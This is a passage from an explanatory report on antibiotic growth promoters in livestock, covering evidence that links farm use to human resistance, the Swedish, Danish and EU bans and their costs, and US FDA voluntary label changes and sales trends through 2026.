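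A national sales total doesn't show how drug use varies between farms, which researchers need to know to link use to resistance. If half the farms in a country stopped using a drug and the other half doubled their use, the total would stay the same, although resistance might be falling on the first group of farms and rising on the second. The Danish studies worked because researchers knew which flocks had eaten avoparcin. With only a national total, they would have had one figure a year, and the drug's effect would have been hard to separate from the many other things that change from year to year.

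Data on antibiotic use is also harder to collect, because it requires records from thousands of farms, vets and feed mills instead of a few drug companies. Representative Henry Waxman introduced a bill in Congress that would have required large American meat producers to report what was in their feed, but the bill made no progress.

DANMAP began four months after Denmark banned avoparcin, so for that drug Danish researchers had to rely on sales records and on the farm studies of 1994 and 1995. Jørgen Schlundt, then director of Denmark's National Food Institute, told Levy that Denmark had started monitoring before it restricted antibiotics so that it would have a baseline, but this is true only of the later restrictions.

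### How much human resistance comes from farms?

By the mid-1990s scientists had good evidence that resistance could move from farms to the wider public. In 1995 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote that studies had shown this spread but not how much it mattered compared with antibiotic use in medicine. More than twenty years later, Hoelzer and colleagues found compelling evidence for every step from drug use on farms to resistant infections in people, but could not say how much of the total burden came from farms.

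VRE provides some of the best evidence that farm drugs account for only a small share of resistance in people. In 1997 it caused more than 15% of the enterococcal infections that patients caught in American hospitals, even though American farmers had never used avoparcin. VRE was a much larger problem there than in Europe, probably because American hospitals used far more vancomycin. Wegener and colleagues argue that travellers or imported food may have brought the first resistant bacteria to the United States, but they offer no direct evidence.

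Genetic comparisons support the same conclusion. Webb and colleagues describe a study that sorted 255 samples of *Enterococcus faecium*, the main species among VRE, into groups with similar DNA. All the samples from pigs and 76% of those from healthy people fell into one group, but 84% of the samples from hospital epidemics in Britain, the United States and Australia belonged to a separate group.

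The main objection to this method is that it compares strains of bacteria, but resistance genes can move between strains. If a pig strain passes *vanA* to a hospital strain in someone's gut, the later infection appears to have a purely human origin. Hammerum and colleagues cite an experiment showing that enterococci can exchange resistance genes in the human gut. Farms might therefore account for a small share of the dangerous strains but a larger share of the resistance genes in them. Nobody can reliably measure farms' share of the genes, because a gene may pass through many bacteria before it reaches a patient.

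Newer genetic studies have found some dangerous strains that seem to come from farms. *Agricultural Origins of a Highly Persistent Lineage of Vancomycin-Resistant Enterococcus faecalis* (2019) traces a long-lasting family of VRE in New Zealand to agriculture. This finding covers a different species of enterococcus in a single country, so it does not conflict with the earlier result and provides little evidence about the overall share that comes from farms.

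*Antimicrobial Resistance and Food Animals* (Vidovic and Vidovic, 2020) summarises a systematic review of what happens when farms use fewer antibiotics. The review covered 179 studies of resistance in animals but only 21 in people. Cutting antibiotic use on farms was associated with lower resistance in the animals and in people who worked with them. The effect on the general public was less certain, mostly because so few studies had measured it. These findings are consistent with farms causing either a small share of resistance in the general public or a large share that nobody has measured well.

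In the nourseothricin study, resistance could be traced to farms only because the drug was not used in human medicine. The study showed that use on pig farms alone could spread a resistance gene to about one in six people who had no contact with pigs. For a drug that doctors also prescribe, the farm contribution might be just as large but impossible to separate from that of medical use. The Danish minister who banned avoparcin also had no estimate of the farm share, and justified the ban as a response to a potential threat to human health.

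## Sweden, Denmark and the European Union: total bans on growth promoters

In 1986, nine years before Denmark banned avoparcin, Sweden banned all growth promoters because its farmers had asked it to. Danish farmers stopped using the last of these drugs at the end of 1999, and the European Union (EU) banned all of them from 2006. A total ban meant that regulators did not have to sort growth promoters into dangerous and harmless ones, as the Swann committee had to, but vets could still prescribe similar drugs for healthy animals.

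### Why Swedish farmers asked for a ban

By the mid-1980s nearly all Swedish feed for pigs and meat chickens contained growth promoters. *The Swedish experience* (Grundin, Blanco-Penedo et al., 2020) traces the ban to journalists' reports that healthy animals were getting thirty tonnes of antibiotics a year. Swedes were already arguing about factory farming, and farmers feared losing the public's trust. According to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals* (Wierup, Wahlström and Bengtsson, 2021), the Federation of Swedish Farmers adopted a policy of restricting antibiotic use in 1981 and requested a total ban in 1984. From 1986 farmers could get antibiotics only on a vet's prescription.

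Some farmers had other reasons. Sven-Erik Johansson, a pig farmer who helped start the campaign, describes his in *Four decades without antibiotics in animal feed*, an interview published by the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences. His crops were doing badly, and he wondered whether manure from medicated pigs was harming organisms in the soil. Researchers and vets thought it was safe, but nobody knew. Johansson switched to feed without growth promoters, which cost more because it was not the standard product. He also began keeping pigs of different ages apart, cleaning on a schedule and vaccinating. By the time the federation voted, he could tell other farmers that pigs grew well without the drugs. Some larger producers still voted against the request.

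A national ban spared farmers like Johansson the extra cost of abstaining alone. The state also gave Swedish pig farmers some protection from the market by regulating prices for most farm products until the early 1990s. That probably made the request less risky, although chicken farmers had to comply without such support.

Sweden, and later the EU, banned growth promoters without proof that they harmed people. Grundin and colleagues write that both relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a serious risk before science has fully established it.

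### Sick piglets and chickens

Cattle, turkeys and older pigs did well without growth promoters, but piglets did not. *Swedish Experience of Banning the Use of Anti-Microbial Growth Promoters* (Swedish Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Fisheries, 2002) reports that deaths after weaning rose by 1.5% in the first year and that piglets took five or six days longer to reach 25 kilograms. The drugs had evidently been preventing disease as well as promoting growth.

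The ban put chickens at risk of necrotic enteritis, a bacterial gut disease. Producers and vets had expected this and agreed on a transition period. In 1987 vets prescribed virginiamycin, which had been a growth promoter before the ban, to nearly every chicken in Sweden. This looked much like what had happened in Britain after the Swann report, but in Sweden it lasted about a year. From 1988 farmers treated only outbreaks, with two days of penicillin in the drinking water. Antibiotic use against the disease fell from about two tonnes of virginiamycin in 1987 to 100 kilograms of penicillin in 1988, and later to almost nothing.

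Farmers managed this by giving chickens feed with less protein, more fibre and added enzymes, and by improving their barns. Greko adds in *Optimising Use of Antimicrobials for Animals* that farmers earned a bonus for good animal care. But farmers also kept feeding chickens ionophores, which are meant to control a parasite but also suppress the bacterium that causes necrotic enteritis, so Swedish chickens never went entirely without routine antibiotics.

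Piglet farms took longer to adjust to Sweden's ban. For several years vets prescribed olaquindox, another former growth promoter, to herds with persistent diarrhoea. In the early 1990s farmers replaced it with zinc oxide, which also prevents diarrhoea but can build up in the environment. Sweden made high doses of zinc oxide prescription-only in 1998, and by that September about 85% of piglets were reaching the fattening stage without zinc oxide or antibiotics. The lasting remedy was better management, with separate sections for each age group, cleaner pens, new feed and, on some farms, deep straw bedding.

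Animal welfare law pushed farms in the same direction. The Animal Welfare Act of 1988 set high standards for housing and preventive care. Swedish rules also limit crowding and prohibit weaning piglets before they are 26 days old. Crowding and early weaning had helped make American pig farms dependent on antibiotics. Wierup and colleagues think the Swedish rules reduced the need for treatment, but found no study that documented the effect.

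Sweden also had advantages that Britain lacked in 1971. Its vets had been barred from selling antibiotics for profit since the 1950s. Its farmers had run joint disease-control programmes for decades. The government had collected national sales figures since 1980, so it could see whether prescriptions were replacing growth promoters.

Sweden's ban removed growth promoters without a lasting rise in other uses of antibiotics in animals. Grundin and colleagues report that Sweden sold 53.4 tonnes of antibiotics for animals in 1984, 36% of it as growth promoters, which leaves about 34 tonnes for other uses. From 1988 to 1993, when growth promoters were no longer used, total sales were steady at about 35 tonnes a year. Sales then fell to 10 tonnes by 2018 as farms had less disease to treat.

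Some of that later fall may reflect fewer animals. Swedish pork production dropped from about 330,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s and 1990s to 250,000 in 2019, and the number of dairy cows fell too. But chicken production more than doubled between 1995 and 2019.

### Denmark's phase-out

Denmark began by banning a single growth promoter, avoparcin, in May 1995, and at first farmers switched to others. By 1996 total growth promoter use was only 9% lower than in 1994, because farmers were using 84% more tylosin. These figures come from the World Health Organization's *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003), a report by ten experts from outside Denmark who reviewed the Danish data in November 2002.

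In January 1998 the Danish government banned virginiamycin. A month later the cattle and chicken industries stopped using all growth promoters, and pig farmers stopped giving them to pigs over 35 kilograms. Pig farmers stopped giving them to younger pigs in December 1999. Use of growth promoters fell from 115,786 kilograms in 1994 to 12,283 in 1999 and 14 in 2001.

The industries took these last steps voluntarily, but consumers were worried and the EU was removing the drugs anyway. In September 1999 the EU banned olaquindox and carbadox because they could poison the workers who handled them. Those two drugs made up 78% of the growth promoters Danish farmers used that year, so pig farmers had little left to give up by December. The pig industry was also unusually well organised. Two farmer-owned slaughterhouse companies handled 95% of Danish pigs, which probably made a joint decision easier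 to enforce.

### Effects on resistance

Resistance in animals fell quickly. While farmers were using growth promoters, 60–80% of *Enterococcus faecium* samples from chickens were resistant to avoparcin, virginiamycin or avilamycin, another growth promoter. After they stopped, 5–35% were resistant. Hammerum and colleagues report that by 2005, fewer than 3% of samples from chickens were resistant to vancomycin.

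Resistance to avoparcin persisted in 15–20% of pig samples for years after farmers stopped using the drug. The WHO panel thought tylosin was probably responsible, because the same bacteria can carry resistance to both drugs. Avoparcin resistance fell once farmers used less tylosin. A ban on avoparcin alone would have left much of the resistance in pigs in place.

The ban had no visible effect on resistance in *E. coli*. The panel had not expected one, because most of the growth promoters act on a different group of bacteria.

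There was much less evidence about people. Danish researchers tested gut bacteria from healthy volunteers in 1996 and again in 2002.

| Bacterium and drug | Resistant in 1996 | Resistant in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| *E. faecium*, a medical relative of virginiamycin | 7 of 24 | 0 of 19 |
| *E. faecium*, vancomycin | 0 of 24 | 0 of 19 |
| *E. faecalis*, erythromycin | 8 of 97 | 10 of 27 |

The first row suggests that resistance fell. If nothing had changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of all seven resistant samples coming from the 1996 group. But the third row shows a large rise, possibly because vets were prescribing more tylosin, which is related to erythromycin. The researchers also recruited the two groups differently, so neither change is certain. The volunteers could not have shown a fall in vancomycin resistance, because none had it to begin with. But a Dutch study described by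 Levy found that vancomycin-resistant enterococci became less common in both animals and healthy people within two years of the avoparcin ban.

None of this shows that fewer patients died, as critics of the bans emphasized. Growth promoters had rarely caused resistant infections in Danish patients even before the ban, and the government aimed to keep it that way. *The European ban on growth-promoting antibiotics and emerging consequences* (2003) argues that the only benefit to people was less resistance in the enterococci they carried, while infections with vancomycin-resistant enterococci rose in Europe, which it attributes to hospitals using more vancomycin. That explanation supports the view that farms contributed only part of the problem, but the rise doesn't show that the bans failed, since infections might have risen further without them.

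### Costs to farmers

The World Health Organization estimated that the Danish phase-out raised the cost of producing a pig by just over 1%, or 7.75 kroner (€1.04), which is about one cent per kilogram of live pig. Chickens needed slightly more feed to gain the same weight, but farmers saved roughly as much by not buying the drugs. Pork production kept growing, although an economic model predicted that Denmark would produce 1.4% fewer pigs than it otherwise would have, and that national income would be 0.03% lower by 2010.

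The estimate for pigs leaves out the cost of changing barns and routines, which the panel could not measure and thought might be substantial for some farms. It is also a national average, and some farms had serious trouble with diarrhoea. In a sample of Danish farms, treatments for diarrhoea in newly weaned pigs rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 per pig per month. Part of that increase would have happened anyway, because the EU banned olaquindox and carbadox to protect workers, and these were the growth promoters that worked best against the diarrhoea.

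Chicken farmers had prepared for a similar problem by setting up a fund to compensate for outbreaks of necrotic enteritis. Vets diagnosed the disease in 25 of 1,700 flocks in the first year, up from one or two flocks a year previously, and farmers claimed only 15% of the money. As in Sweden, ionophores probably kept the number of cases down.

Opponents often described the damage as much worse. Schlundt and Aarestrup (2017), in *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*, respond to a review's claim that gut infections had risen by 600%. They could not find that figure in either of the references the review cited. The review also reported a rise in piglet deaths from 2.7% to 3.5%, but it compared only the years just before and just after the ban. Schlundt and Aarestrup had both worked on the Danish programme and were hardly neutral, but readers can check the references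 themselves.

Another prediction was that animals without growth promoters would carry more of the bacteria that cause food poisoning. *Antimicrobial Growth Promoters and Salmonella spp., Campylobacter spp. in Poultry and Swine* (Evans and Wegener, 2003) reported less *Salmonella* in Danish chickens, pigs and pork after the phase-out, and no change in *Campylobacter* in chickens. Denmark was running a large campaign against *Salmonella* at the time, which is the more likely reason for the fall, but the result still counts against the prediction.

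Industry had a better case when it questioned the ban's claimed benefits. In The Pig Site's *Industry Coalition Questions WHO Recommendation On Antibiotics* (2003), a coalition of companies complained that WHO was recommending the Danish policy to other countries on the presumption that it would raise consumer confidence and probably improve health. The first presumption looks doubtful, because about three in five Europeans did not know that growth promoters were banned, according to a 2022 survey cited by Dimuccio, Conforti and colleagues (2026) in *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock*.

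### The EU bans

When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, it had to justify keeping its stricter law on growth promoters. The Swedish government commission's *Antimicrobial feed additives*, written for that purpose, conceded that growth promoters had economic benefits but questioned whether these were worth having in the long run, especially for animal health and welfare. Wierup and colleagues think this evidence and Swedish lobbying probably helped bring about the later EU ban.

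The EU banned antibiotic growth promoters in stages. Its ban on avoparcin took effect in April 1997, after Denmark, Germany and Norway raised concerns (Beber, Aragrande and Canali, 2025, *Policies and strategies to control antimicrobial resistance in livestock production*). In 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, voted to ban virginiamycin, bacitracin, tylosin and spiramycin from July 1999, because doctors used drugs from the same classes. A 2003 regulation banned all remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006.

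The 1998 decision went against the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition, which had not found the Danish evidence on virginiamycin strong enough to support a ban. But in 1999 another EU advisory body, the Scientific Steering Committee, recommended phasing out growth promoters.

### How much evidence precaution requires

Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the 1998 ban. Alpharma brought a similar case over bacitracin. The court ruled against both companies on 11 September 2002. According to a United Nations Environment Programme summary, Pfizer's main arguments were that the Council had assessed the risk wrongly, misapplied the precautionary principle and failed to give proper reasons. The court rejected them all.

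Under the ruling, quoted in the legal commentary *precautionary principle new developments in the case law*, a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", and regulators do not have to wait until people are harmed. But they may not act on "mere conjecture" that nobody has tested scientifically. The Council could also depart from its scientific committee's advice, as long as it gave adequate scientific reasons.

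Virginiamycin fell between these limits. Researchers knew that it bred resistant bacteria in animals and that those bacteria also resisted a related drug used in people. They had not shown that farm use had caused patients' treatment to fail, but the ruling allowed the Council to act without that evidence.

This standard leaves governments a lot of freedom. It defines when they may ban a product but not when they must, so given the same evidence, one government could ban a drug that another leaves on sale. The range between conjecture and proof is also wide, so both weak and strong cases can meet the standard.

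The American legal standard was not very different, but in Europe delay hurt Pfizer, which lost its market there for virginiamycin as a growth promoter in July 1999 and then waited three years for a ruling.

### Did prescriptions replace growth promoters?

Opponents of bans often argue that farmers will get the same drugs by prescription instead. Danish figures from the World Health Organization seem at first to support this argument.

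| Year | Growth promoters (kg) | Prescribed antibiotics for farm animals (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 115,786 | 89,900 | 205,686 |
| 1996 | 105,548 | 48,000 | 153,548 |
| 1998 | 49,294 | 57,300 | 106,594 |
| 1999 | 12,283 | 61,900 | 74,183 |
| 2001 | 14 | 93,700 | 93,714 |

Prescribed use almost doubled between 1996 and 2001. But even if the ban caused all of this increase, prescriptions replaced only about 43% of the growth promoters by weight, and total use still fell.

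The result also depends heavily on the starting year. Prescribed use in 2001 was only slightly higher than in 1994. It had dropped sharply in between, probably because Denmark limited preventive use in 1995 and capped vets' profits from selling antibiotics. Seen this way, the phase-out cancelled most of the gain from an earlier reform. But the 1994 figure comes from a different and possibly incomplete source, so the earlier drop may have been larger than it appears.

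The total weight of antibiotics used is a poor measure of how much they encourage resistance. Before the phase-out, most Danish pigs and chickens ate antibiotics for most of their lives. In 2001 the average pig got them for about 8 days out of 170, and the average chicken for less than half a day. Farmers had used tylosin both to promote growth and to treat disease. Vets prescribed more of it after the phase-out, but total use fell by almost nine-tenths, and erythromycin resistance in *E. faecium* from pigs dropped from 80% to under 20%.

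Substitution still did some harm. Much of the increase was in tetracyclines, penicillins and drugs related to erythromycin, all of which doctors also prescribe. Tetracycline use more than doubled between 1996 and 2001, and tetracycline resistance became more common in *Salmonella* from pigs. The panel thought this would rarely affect patients, since Danish doctors no longer treated *Salmonella* with tetracycline.

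Dewulf and colleagues report that treatment also increased in the Netherlands after the ban on growth promoters, but not in Norway. The Danish and Dutch increases were temporary, as they say, but both countries had to introduce further controls, this time on prescriptions, to bring treatment back down.

The Dutch government set targets for reducing antibiotic use and began comparing farms and vets with their peers. Comparison matters because a vet who prescribes twice as much as others may believe this is normal. According to Beber and colleagues, the government, vets and livestock industries set up a veterinary medicines authority. From 2011 farms had to have a health plan and a treatment plan, and to register every antibiotic that a vet prescribed or delivered. Industry quality schemes, which many farms belonged to, added strict limits on certain drugs.

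Denmark introduced its Yellow Card scheme in 2010, using the farm records it had collected for a decade. Under the rules described by the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, EMA and EFSA, the government set limits for each age group of pigs, initially at twice the average use. A farm above the limit had to get an action plan from its vet. If the plan failed, the farm faced unannounced inspections at its own expense and could lose the right to give antibiotics in feed and water. The government wanted a 10% cut by 2013. Use per pig fell by 25% between 2009 and 2011, mostly because vets prescribed fewer drugs for gut disease. Such a large, rapid fall suggests that many of the earlier treatments had been unnecessary.

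The claim that bans only cause substitution is therefore wrong for Sweden and Denmark, although both saw some of it.

### EU limits on preventive use since 2022

The EU did not strictly limit preventive use of antibiotics until January 2022, more than fifty years after the Swann committee had found such use hard to justify. Dimuccio and colleagues summarise the rules, which let vets prescribe antibiotics to prevent disease only in exceptional cases. When some animals in a group are ill, a vet may treat the rest to stop the infection from spreading, but must justify doing so. Italy goes further and expects vets to identify the bacterium and test which drugs work against it. The EU has also reserved some antibiotics for people, including the whole class to which vancomycin and avoparcin belong.

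Older farm surveys show why such rules were needed. Dewulf and colleagues describe a study of 180 pig farms in nine European countries, in which the typical pig received antibiotics on about 18 days of a 200-day life. The reason farms most often recorded for treatment was "general". Almost 12% of the farms gave no group treatments, so routine medication was not essential to raising pigs indoors.

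European sales of farm antibiotics were already falling before the new rules. In the 25 countries with complete records, sales relative to the weight of livestock fell by 43.2% between 2011 and 2020. The 2006 ban can't directly explain this fall, because growth promoters were already gone by 2011. National targets, better hygiene and closer control of prescriptions are more likely causes, but their effects are hard to separate. Beber and colleagues compared policies and sales in 27 countries from 2015 to 2022 and found that better training for vets was associated with lower use. However, governments had graded their own policies, and some may have graded them too generously.

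The EU now aims to halve sales of farm antibiotics between 2018 and 2030. In 2020, national sales in the European data ranged from 2.3 to 393.9 milligrams per kilogram of livestock. Countries keep different kinds of animals, which explains part of this gap. Disease, farm hygiene and the habits of vets and farmers also contribute, and a ban on growth promoters does little to change them.

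## Voluntary limits by US regulators and meat companies

In December 2013 the FDA asked drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics as growth promoters. The request had no legal force, and the FDA had dropped its proposals for a ban two years earlier. Nearly every company agreed. From January 2017 American farmers could no longer legally use these drugs to make animals grow faster, and sales fell by a third in a year. But farmers could still give the same drugs to healthy animals to prevent disease, and by 2024 sales had partly recovered.

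### The 2013 request

A drug's label lists the uses that the FDA has approved. The FDA's *New Animal Drugs and New Animal Drug Combination Products* (2013) asked companies to remove faster weight gain and better feed efficiency from the labels of medically important antibiotics given in feed or water, and to put all remaining uses under a vet's control. The request covered seven classes of drug, including penicillins and tetracyclines. Companies had three months to declare their intentions and three years to make the changes. The FDA said it would consider further action under existing law if progress was too slow.

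The request was voluntary for drug companies, but once a company removed growth promotion from a label, farmers could no longer legally use the feed for that purpose. American law forbids anyone, including vets, to use medicated feed for a purpose not on its label. Makers of generic copies also had little choice, because a generic's label generally has to match the original's, and the FDA could suspend a generic drug whose label didn't.

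The FDA could therefore change the rules for every American farm at once if a few drug companies agreed, so no farmer had to limit antibiotic use alone.

By March 2014, 25 of the 26 companies had agreed, and their drugs made up 99.95% of the affected sales, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reports That 25 of 26 Antibiotic Makers Will Comply* (2014). On 3 January 2017, in a statement carried by the swine vets' association AASV, the FDA announced that companies had changed or withdrawn every affected approval. Companies withdrew 84 of the 292 approvals entirely, according to Food Dive. They moved more than 90 drugs for drinking water to prescription, and 115 feed drugs to a "veterinary feed directive", a vet's written order for medicated feed.

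### Why the companies agreed

The two largest makers, Elanco and Zoetis, accepted the FDA's plan on the day it was announced, as did the Animal Health Institute, the trade association that had criticised the FDA's withdrawal of enrofloxacin in 2005. MPR News' *Drug companies accept FDA plan to phase out some animal antibiotic uses* (2013) reports that the institute's Richard Carnevale hoped the change would dispel a common belief that farmers used most of their antibiotics to promote growth. He said most went to preventing or treating disease, but nobody could check this because the government did not collect the data.

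The companies also expected to lose little. *World's largest animal health firm* (2014), a summary of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, puts Zoetis's antibiotic sales at $1.2 billion a year, more than a quarter of its revenue. Zoetis's chief executive told analysts that he expected the world market for antibiotics to keep growing, and the pressure he described was in Europe. Public health advocates quoted in Food Safety News' *Antibiotic Advocates Target Growth Promotion Marketing Loophole* noted that manufacturers had said they did not expect the change to affect their revenues. Companies have reason to be careful about what they tell investors, so this is decent evidence of what they believed. American sales then fell much further than such statements implied.

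Legal pressure may have helped too. The district court's order to begin withdrawal proceedings for penicillin and tetracyclines was still in force when the companies agreed. A company that voluntarily gave up growth promotion could hope to avoid a hearing on its drugs' other uses.

### What remained legal

The FDA classed prevention as a therapeutic use, alongside treatment. In its guidance, it gave the examples of cattle about to travel, which are more likely to fall ill from the stress, and chickens at risk of necrotic enteritis. It said vets should not medicate apparently healthy animals without any sign that they were at risk of a specific disease, but it left that judgement to the vets.

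Pew Charitable Trusts' *Gaps in FDA's Antibiotics Policy* (2014) compared the approved doses on the labels of all 287 products then on the FDA's list. Farmers could use 66 of them to prevent disease in at least one species, with no time limit, at doses entirely within the range for growth promotion. If a product was approved for cattle at 70 milligrams per animal per day for both purposes, for example, a farmer with a vet's order could keep feeding the same cattle the same dose and give prevention as the reason. Another 26 labels allowed farmers to "maintain" weight gain in animals with a vaguely described illness, such as respiratory disease. The FDA did not count this use as growth promotion.

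Britain's Swann committee had faced the same problem in 1969. The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future predicted in 2013 that farmers would relabel their antibiotic use as prevention.

The FDA set a stricter standard for new preventive uses, requiring companies to show that each use worked, at a dose meant to fight disease and for a fixed number of days. Old preventive uses were exempt, and companies kept them, even though the FDA had approved many of them decades earlier and, according to Pew, researchers had since published little or no evidence that the doses prevented infection. FAIRR's *Animal pharma* notes that Phibro, which bought Zoetis's medicated feed business in 2024, removed its growth claims in 2017 but not its preventive ones.

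Critics doubted that vets would restrain farmers. One, quoted in FeedNavigator's *Animal Health Institute hits back* (2015), said that some vets work for the livestock producer, and asked whether they would phone in prescriptions from another state without seeing the farm. A vet who prescribed an antibiotic for growth could lose their licence, but the vet's purpose would be hard to prove when the dose for prevention was the same. Danish officials could compare each vet's prescriptions with those of other vets, while the FDA had only sales figures.

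### Sales since 2015

Sales of medically important antibiotics for American farm animals peaked in 2015 at about 9.7 million kilograms. They fell 43% by 2017, according to the Vox article *The alarming rise in antibiotic use by the meat industry* (2025). Farm Forward reports that sales fell by a third from 2016 to 2017 alone. Together these figures imply that sales had already dropped about 14% in 2016, before the new rules took full effect.

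The FDA describes antibiotic sales after 2017 as generally stable, though they rose 10% between 2017 and 2023, according to Vet Candy's *Sharp Rise in Livestock Antibiotic Use Raises Alarms for Human Health*. In 2024 they rose another 16%, to 7.1 million kilograms. Sales were then 27% below their 2015 peak, compared with 37% below it in 2023, so the increase reversed more than a quarter of the earlier decline. The FDA published these figures on 5 December 2025, and they were still the latest available in November 2026.

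The national total does not show the large differences between species. The table uses Farm Forward's calculations from FDA data, except for the shares of sales, which come from CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*.

| Animal | Sold per kg of animal, 2016 (mg) | Sold per kg of animal, 2024 (mg) | Change | Share of 2024 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys | 223.5 | 255.0 | +14% | 11% |
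| Pigs | 193.4 | 169.1 | −13% | 43% |
| Cattle | 74.4 | 61.6 | −17% | 41% |
| Chickens | 20.4 | 9.2 | −55% | 4% |

The FDA cautions against using its weight-adjusted data to compare species, but the data can show how antibiotic sales for each species have changed. Sales per kilogram of turkey rose by a third in one year to reach the highest level in the data in 2024. Sales per kilogram of chicken had fallen by about three-quarters by 2023, then rebounded.

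The trend in antibiotic sales for pigs depends heavily on the starting year. Sales per kilogram are 13% lower than in 2016, but Food Animal Concerns Trust's *Use of antibiotics in the U.S. Meat Industry Skyrocketed Last Year* reports that total sales for pigs were 50% higher in 2024 than in 2017, and those for cattle 25% higher. Pig farmers seem to have reversed most of the cut they made when the rules changed.

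### Why sales fell

The FDA's request is the most likely cause of the sudden drop in sales in 2017. If farmers had only relabelled growth promotion as prevention, sales would have stayed about the same, so the critics' prediction was wrong at first. Some farmers must have stopped using the drugs, but the sales figures don't show whether they had wanted them only for growth or found getting a vet's order too much trouble. The smaller drop in 2016 is also ambiguous, since farmers may have been preparing for the change.

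Demand from meat buyers probably explains much of the difference between species. The same rules applied to chickens and turkeys, yet antibiotic sales per kilogram fell by more than half for chickens and rose for turkeys. Held (2026), in *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024*, credits both the change in federal rules and public opposition, which led food companies to cut their use of antibiotics. Large chicken companies typically own the birds and supply the feed, so one company's decision can change how thousands of farms raise them. Chickens also live for only about six weeks, so they have less time than pigs to fall ill.

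A label can let farms charge more for meat raised without antibiotics. In the earlier example, a farm that gave up the drug while others kept using it lost $2 a pig, so it would break even if shoppers paid $2 more for the meat from each pig. Earthjustice's *Executive Summary of Citizen Petition* (2026) cites a national poll in which three-quarters of Americans said they would pay more for such meat. But people may not pay as much in a shop as they say they would in a survey, and a pig farmer has to recover the extra cost of raising the whole animal even if only some cuts sell at the higher price.

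"No antibiotics ever" pledges are stricter than the FDA's rules because they exclude antibiotics for treatment as well as for growth promotion and prevention. A meat company that treats a sick flock has to sell those birds under another label, so a pledge becomes more expensive in years with more disease, and no law requires the company to renew it. The 2017 label changes are harder to reverse because a drug company would need new FDA approval to restore its growth claim.

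The shrinking benefit of growth promoters explains the timing less well, because a gradual decline over decades would not make sales drop by a third in one year. But it helps to explain why farmers and drug companies resisted so little in 2013, after fighting Donald Kennedy's proposals so hard in 1977. By 2013, many farms could do without the drugs. Earthjustice cites US Department of Agriculture surveys in which more than half of cattle feedlots, including over 30% of the largest, used no antibiotics in feed, as did more than 20% of conventional sites raising newly weaned pigs.

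### Why sales rose in 2024

The rules on growth promotion did not loosen in 2024. If anything, vets had more control than before, because the last over-the-counter antibiotics for animals had left the market by 2023, according to CIDRAP. Meat output grew by less than 1% in 2024.

The poultry industry blames the rise on avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus, because farmers use antibiotics against the bacterial infections that follow it. Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust, a group that campaigns against antibiotic overuse, told CIDRAP that the virus could hardly account for a rise of almost 80% in chickens. Farm Forward adds that British farmers have dealt with the virus since the 1980s and still cut antibiotic use in turkeys by 82% between 2014 and 2024. This shows that large cuts are possible despite the virus, but British farmers have had forty years to adapt to it.

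Even if the virus explains the entire increase in poultry, it explains only a minority of the national increase. Antibiotic sales for chickens rose 79%, but from such a low base that this increase made up about an eighth of the national total. Adding turkeys brings the poultry share to between a quarter and a third. Most of the rest must have gone to pigs and cattle. More than four-fifths of the national increase was in tetracyclines, which farmers mostly give in feed and which the FDA had tried to restrict in 1977.

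Weaker demand for antibiotic-free meat would first raise antibiotic sales for chickens, where companies had cut use the most. The jump in sales for chickens fits that explanation, but it fits the virus equally well, and neither explains the increases for pigs and cattle. Roach blames the lack of reduction targets and rules that still allow farms to medicate animals without a diagnosed infection. Both conditions had existed since 2017, so they can explain why nothing stopped the rise but not why it happened in 2024.

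Sales data can't settle the question. Some of the 2024 increase could come from feed mills and distributors rebuilding their stocks. The 2025 figures should help show whether the increase was temporary.

### The 2026 request for duration limits

In February 2026 the FDA made a second voluntary request, about how long farmers may feed these drugs. FDA (2026) had identified more than 100 feed drugs with no defined duration for at least one approved use. One is tylosin, which farmers feed to cattle to reduce liver abscesses. According to CIDRAP's *FDA issues new guidance on antibiotic use in food-producing animals*, cattle may receive it for as long as 100 days, which could breed bacteria that resist related drugs doctors prescribe.

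The FDA's *Defining Durations of Use for Approved Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs* (2026) asks companies to add a typical duration and a maximum to each label. The maximum can be a number of days or, for some diseases, an age or weight, but companies should not write "feed until market weight". As in 2013, a limit becomes binding on vets and farmers once it is on the label. Companies have about three years to comply. The FDA first announced in September 2016 that it would work on this problem, so the change will have taken more than twelve years even if every company meets the timetable.

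How much the limits reduce use will depend on their length, which companies will propose. A coalition that included Roach's group had asked for a default maximum of 21 days, with longer periods only for companies that supplied evidence of safety. The FDA's 2003 guidance had advised against exceeding 21 days when the risk of resistance was medium or high. The 2026 guidance sets no such default. Roach complains that it bases the limits only on the animal's health needs. That is mostly fair, since the criteria for the maximum concern the course of the disease and the vet's need for flexibility. However, the guidance does give resistance as the reason for limits and asks for a statement about it on the label.

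### The June 2026 petition

In June 2026 a coalition of 65 health, environmental, consumer and animal welfare groups asked the FDA for binding rules. According to CIDRAP's *Petition urges FDA to end routine antibiotic use on farms*, they want the agency to withdraw approval for using medically important antibiotics in feed and water when no animal has a diagnosed illness. They also want reduction targets for each part of the industry and reports from farms on their antibiotic use by species and sector. Wallace (2026), in *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use*, adds that the petition would bar farmers from medicating whole groups of animals for more than 21 days in many situations.

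The groups argue that preventive use is dangerous and unnecessary, and they point to feedlots and pig farms that already manage without antibiotics in feed. Those farms show that abstaining is possible, but they may have better buildings or healthier animals than the farms that still use the drugs. The FDA has long held that preventive use can be necessary for animals' health, and piglets in Sweden fell ill more often after the country's ban until farmers changed how they raised them.

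The petition overstates how settled the science is. Earthjustice, the environmental law group that published the petition's summary, calls the danger "well known and undisputed" and suggests that farm antibiotics probably cause well over 20% of resistant infections in hospitals. It reasons that *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* alone account for about that share of resistant infections nationally. But this estimate attributes every resistant infection with those two germs to farm drug use, and it applies a national share to hospital infections.

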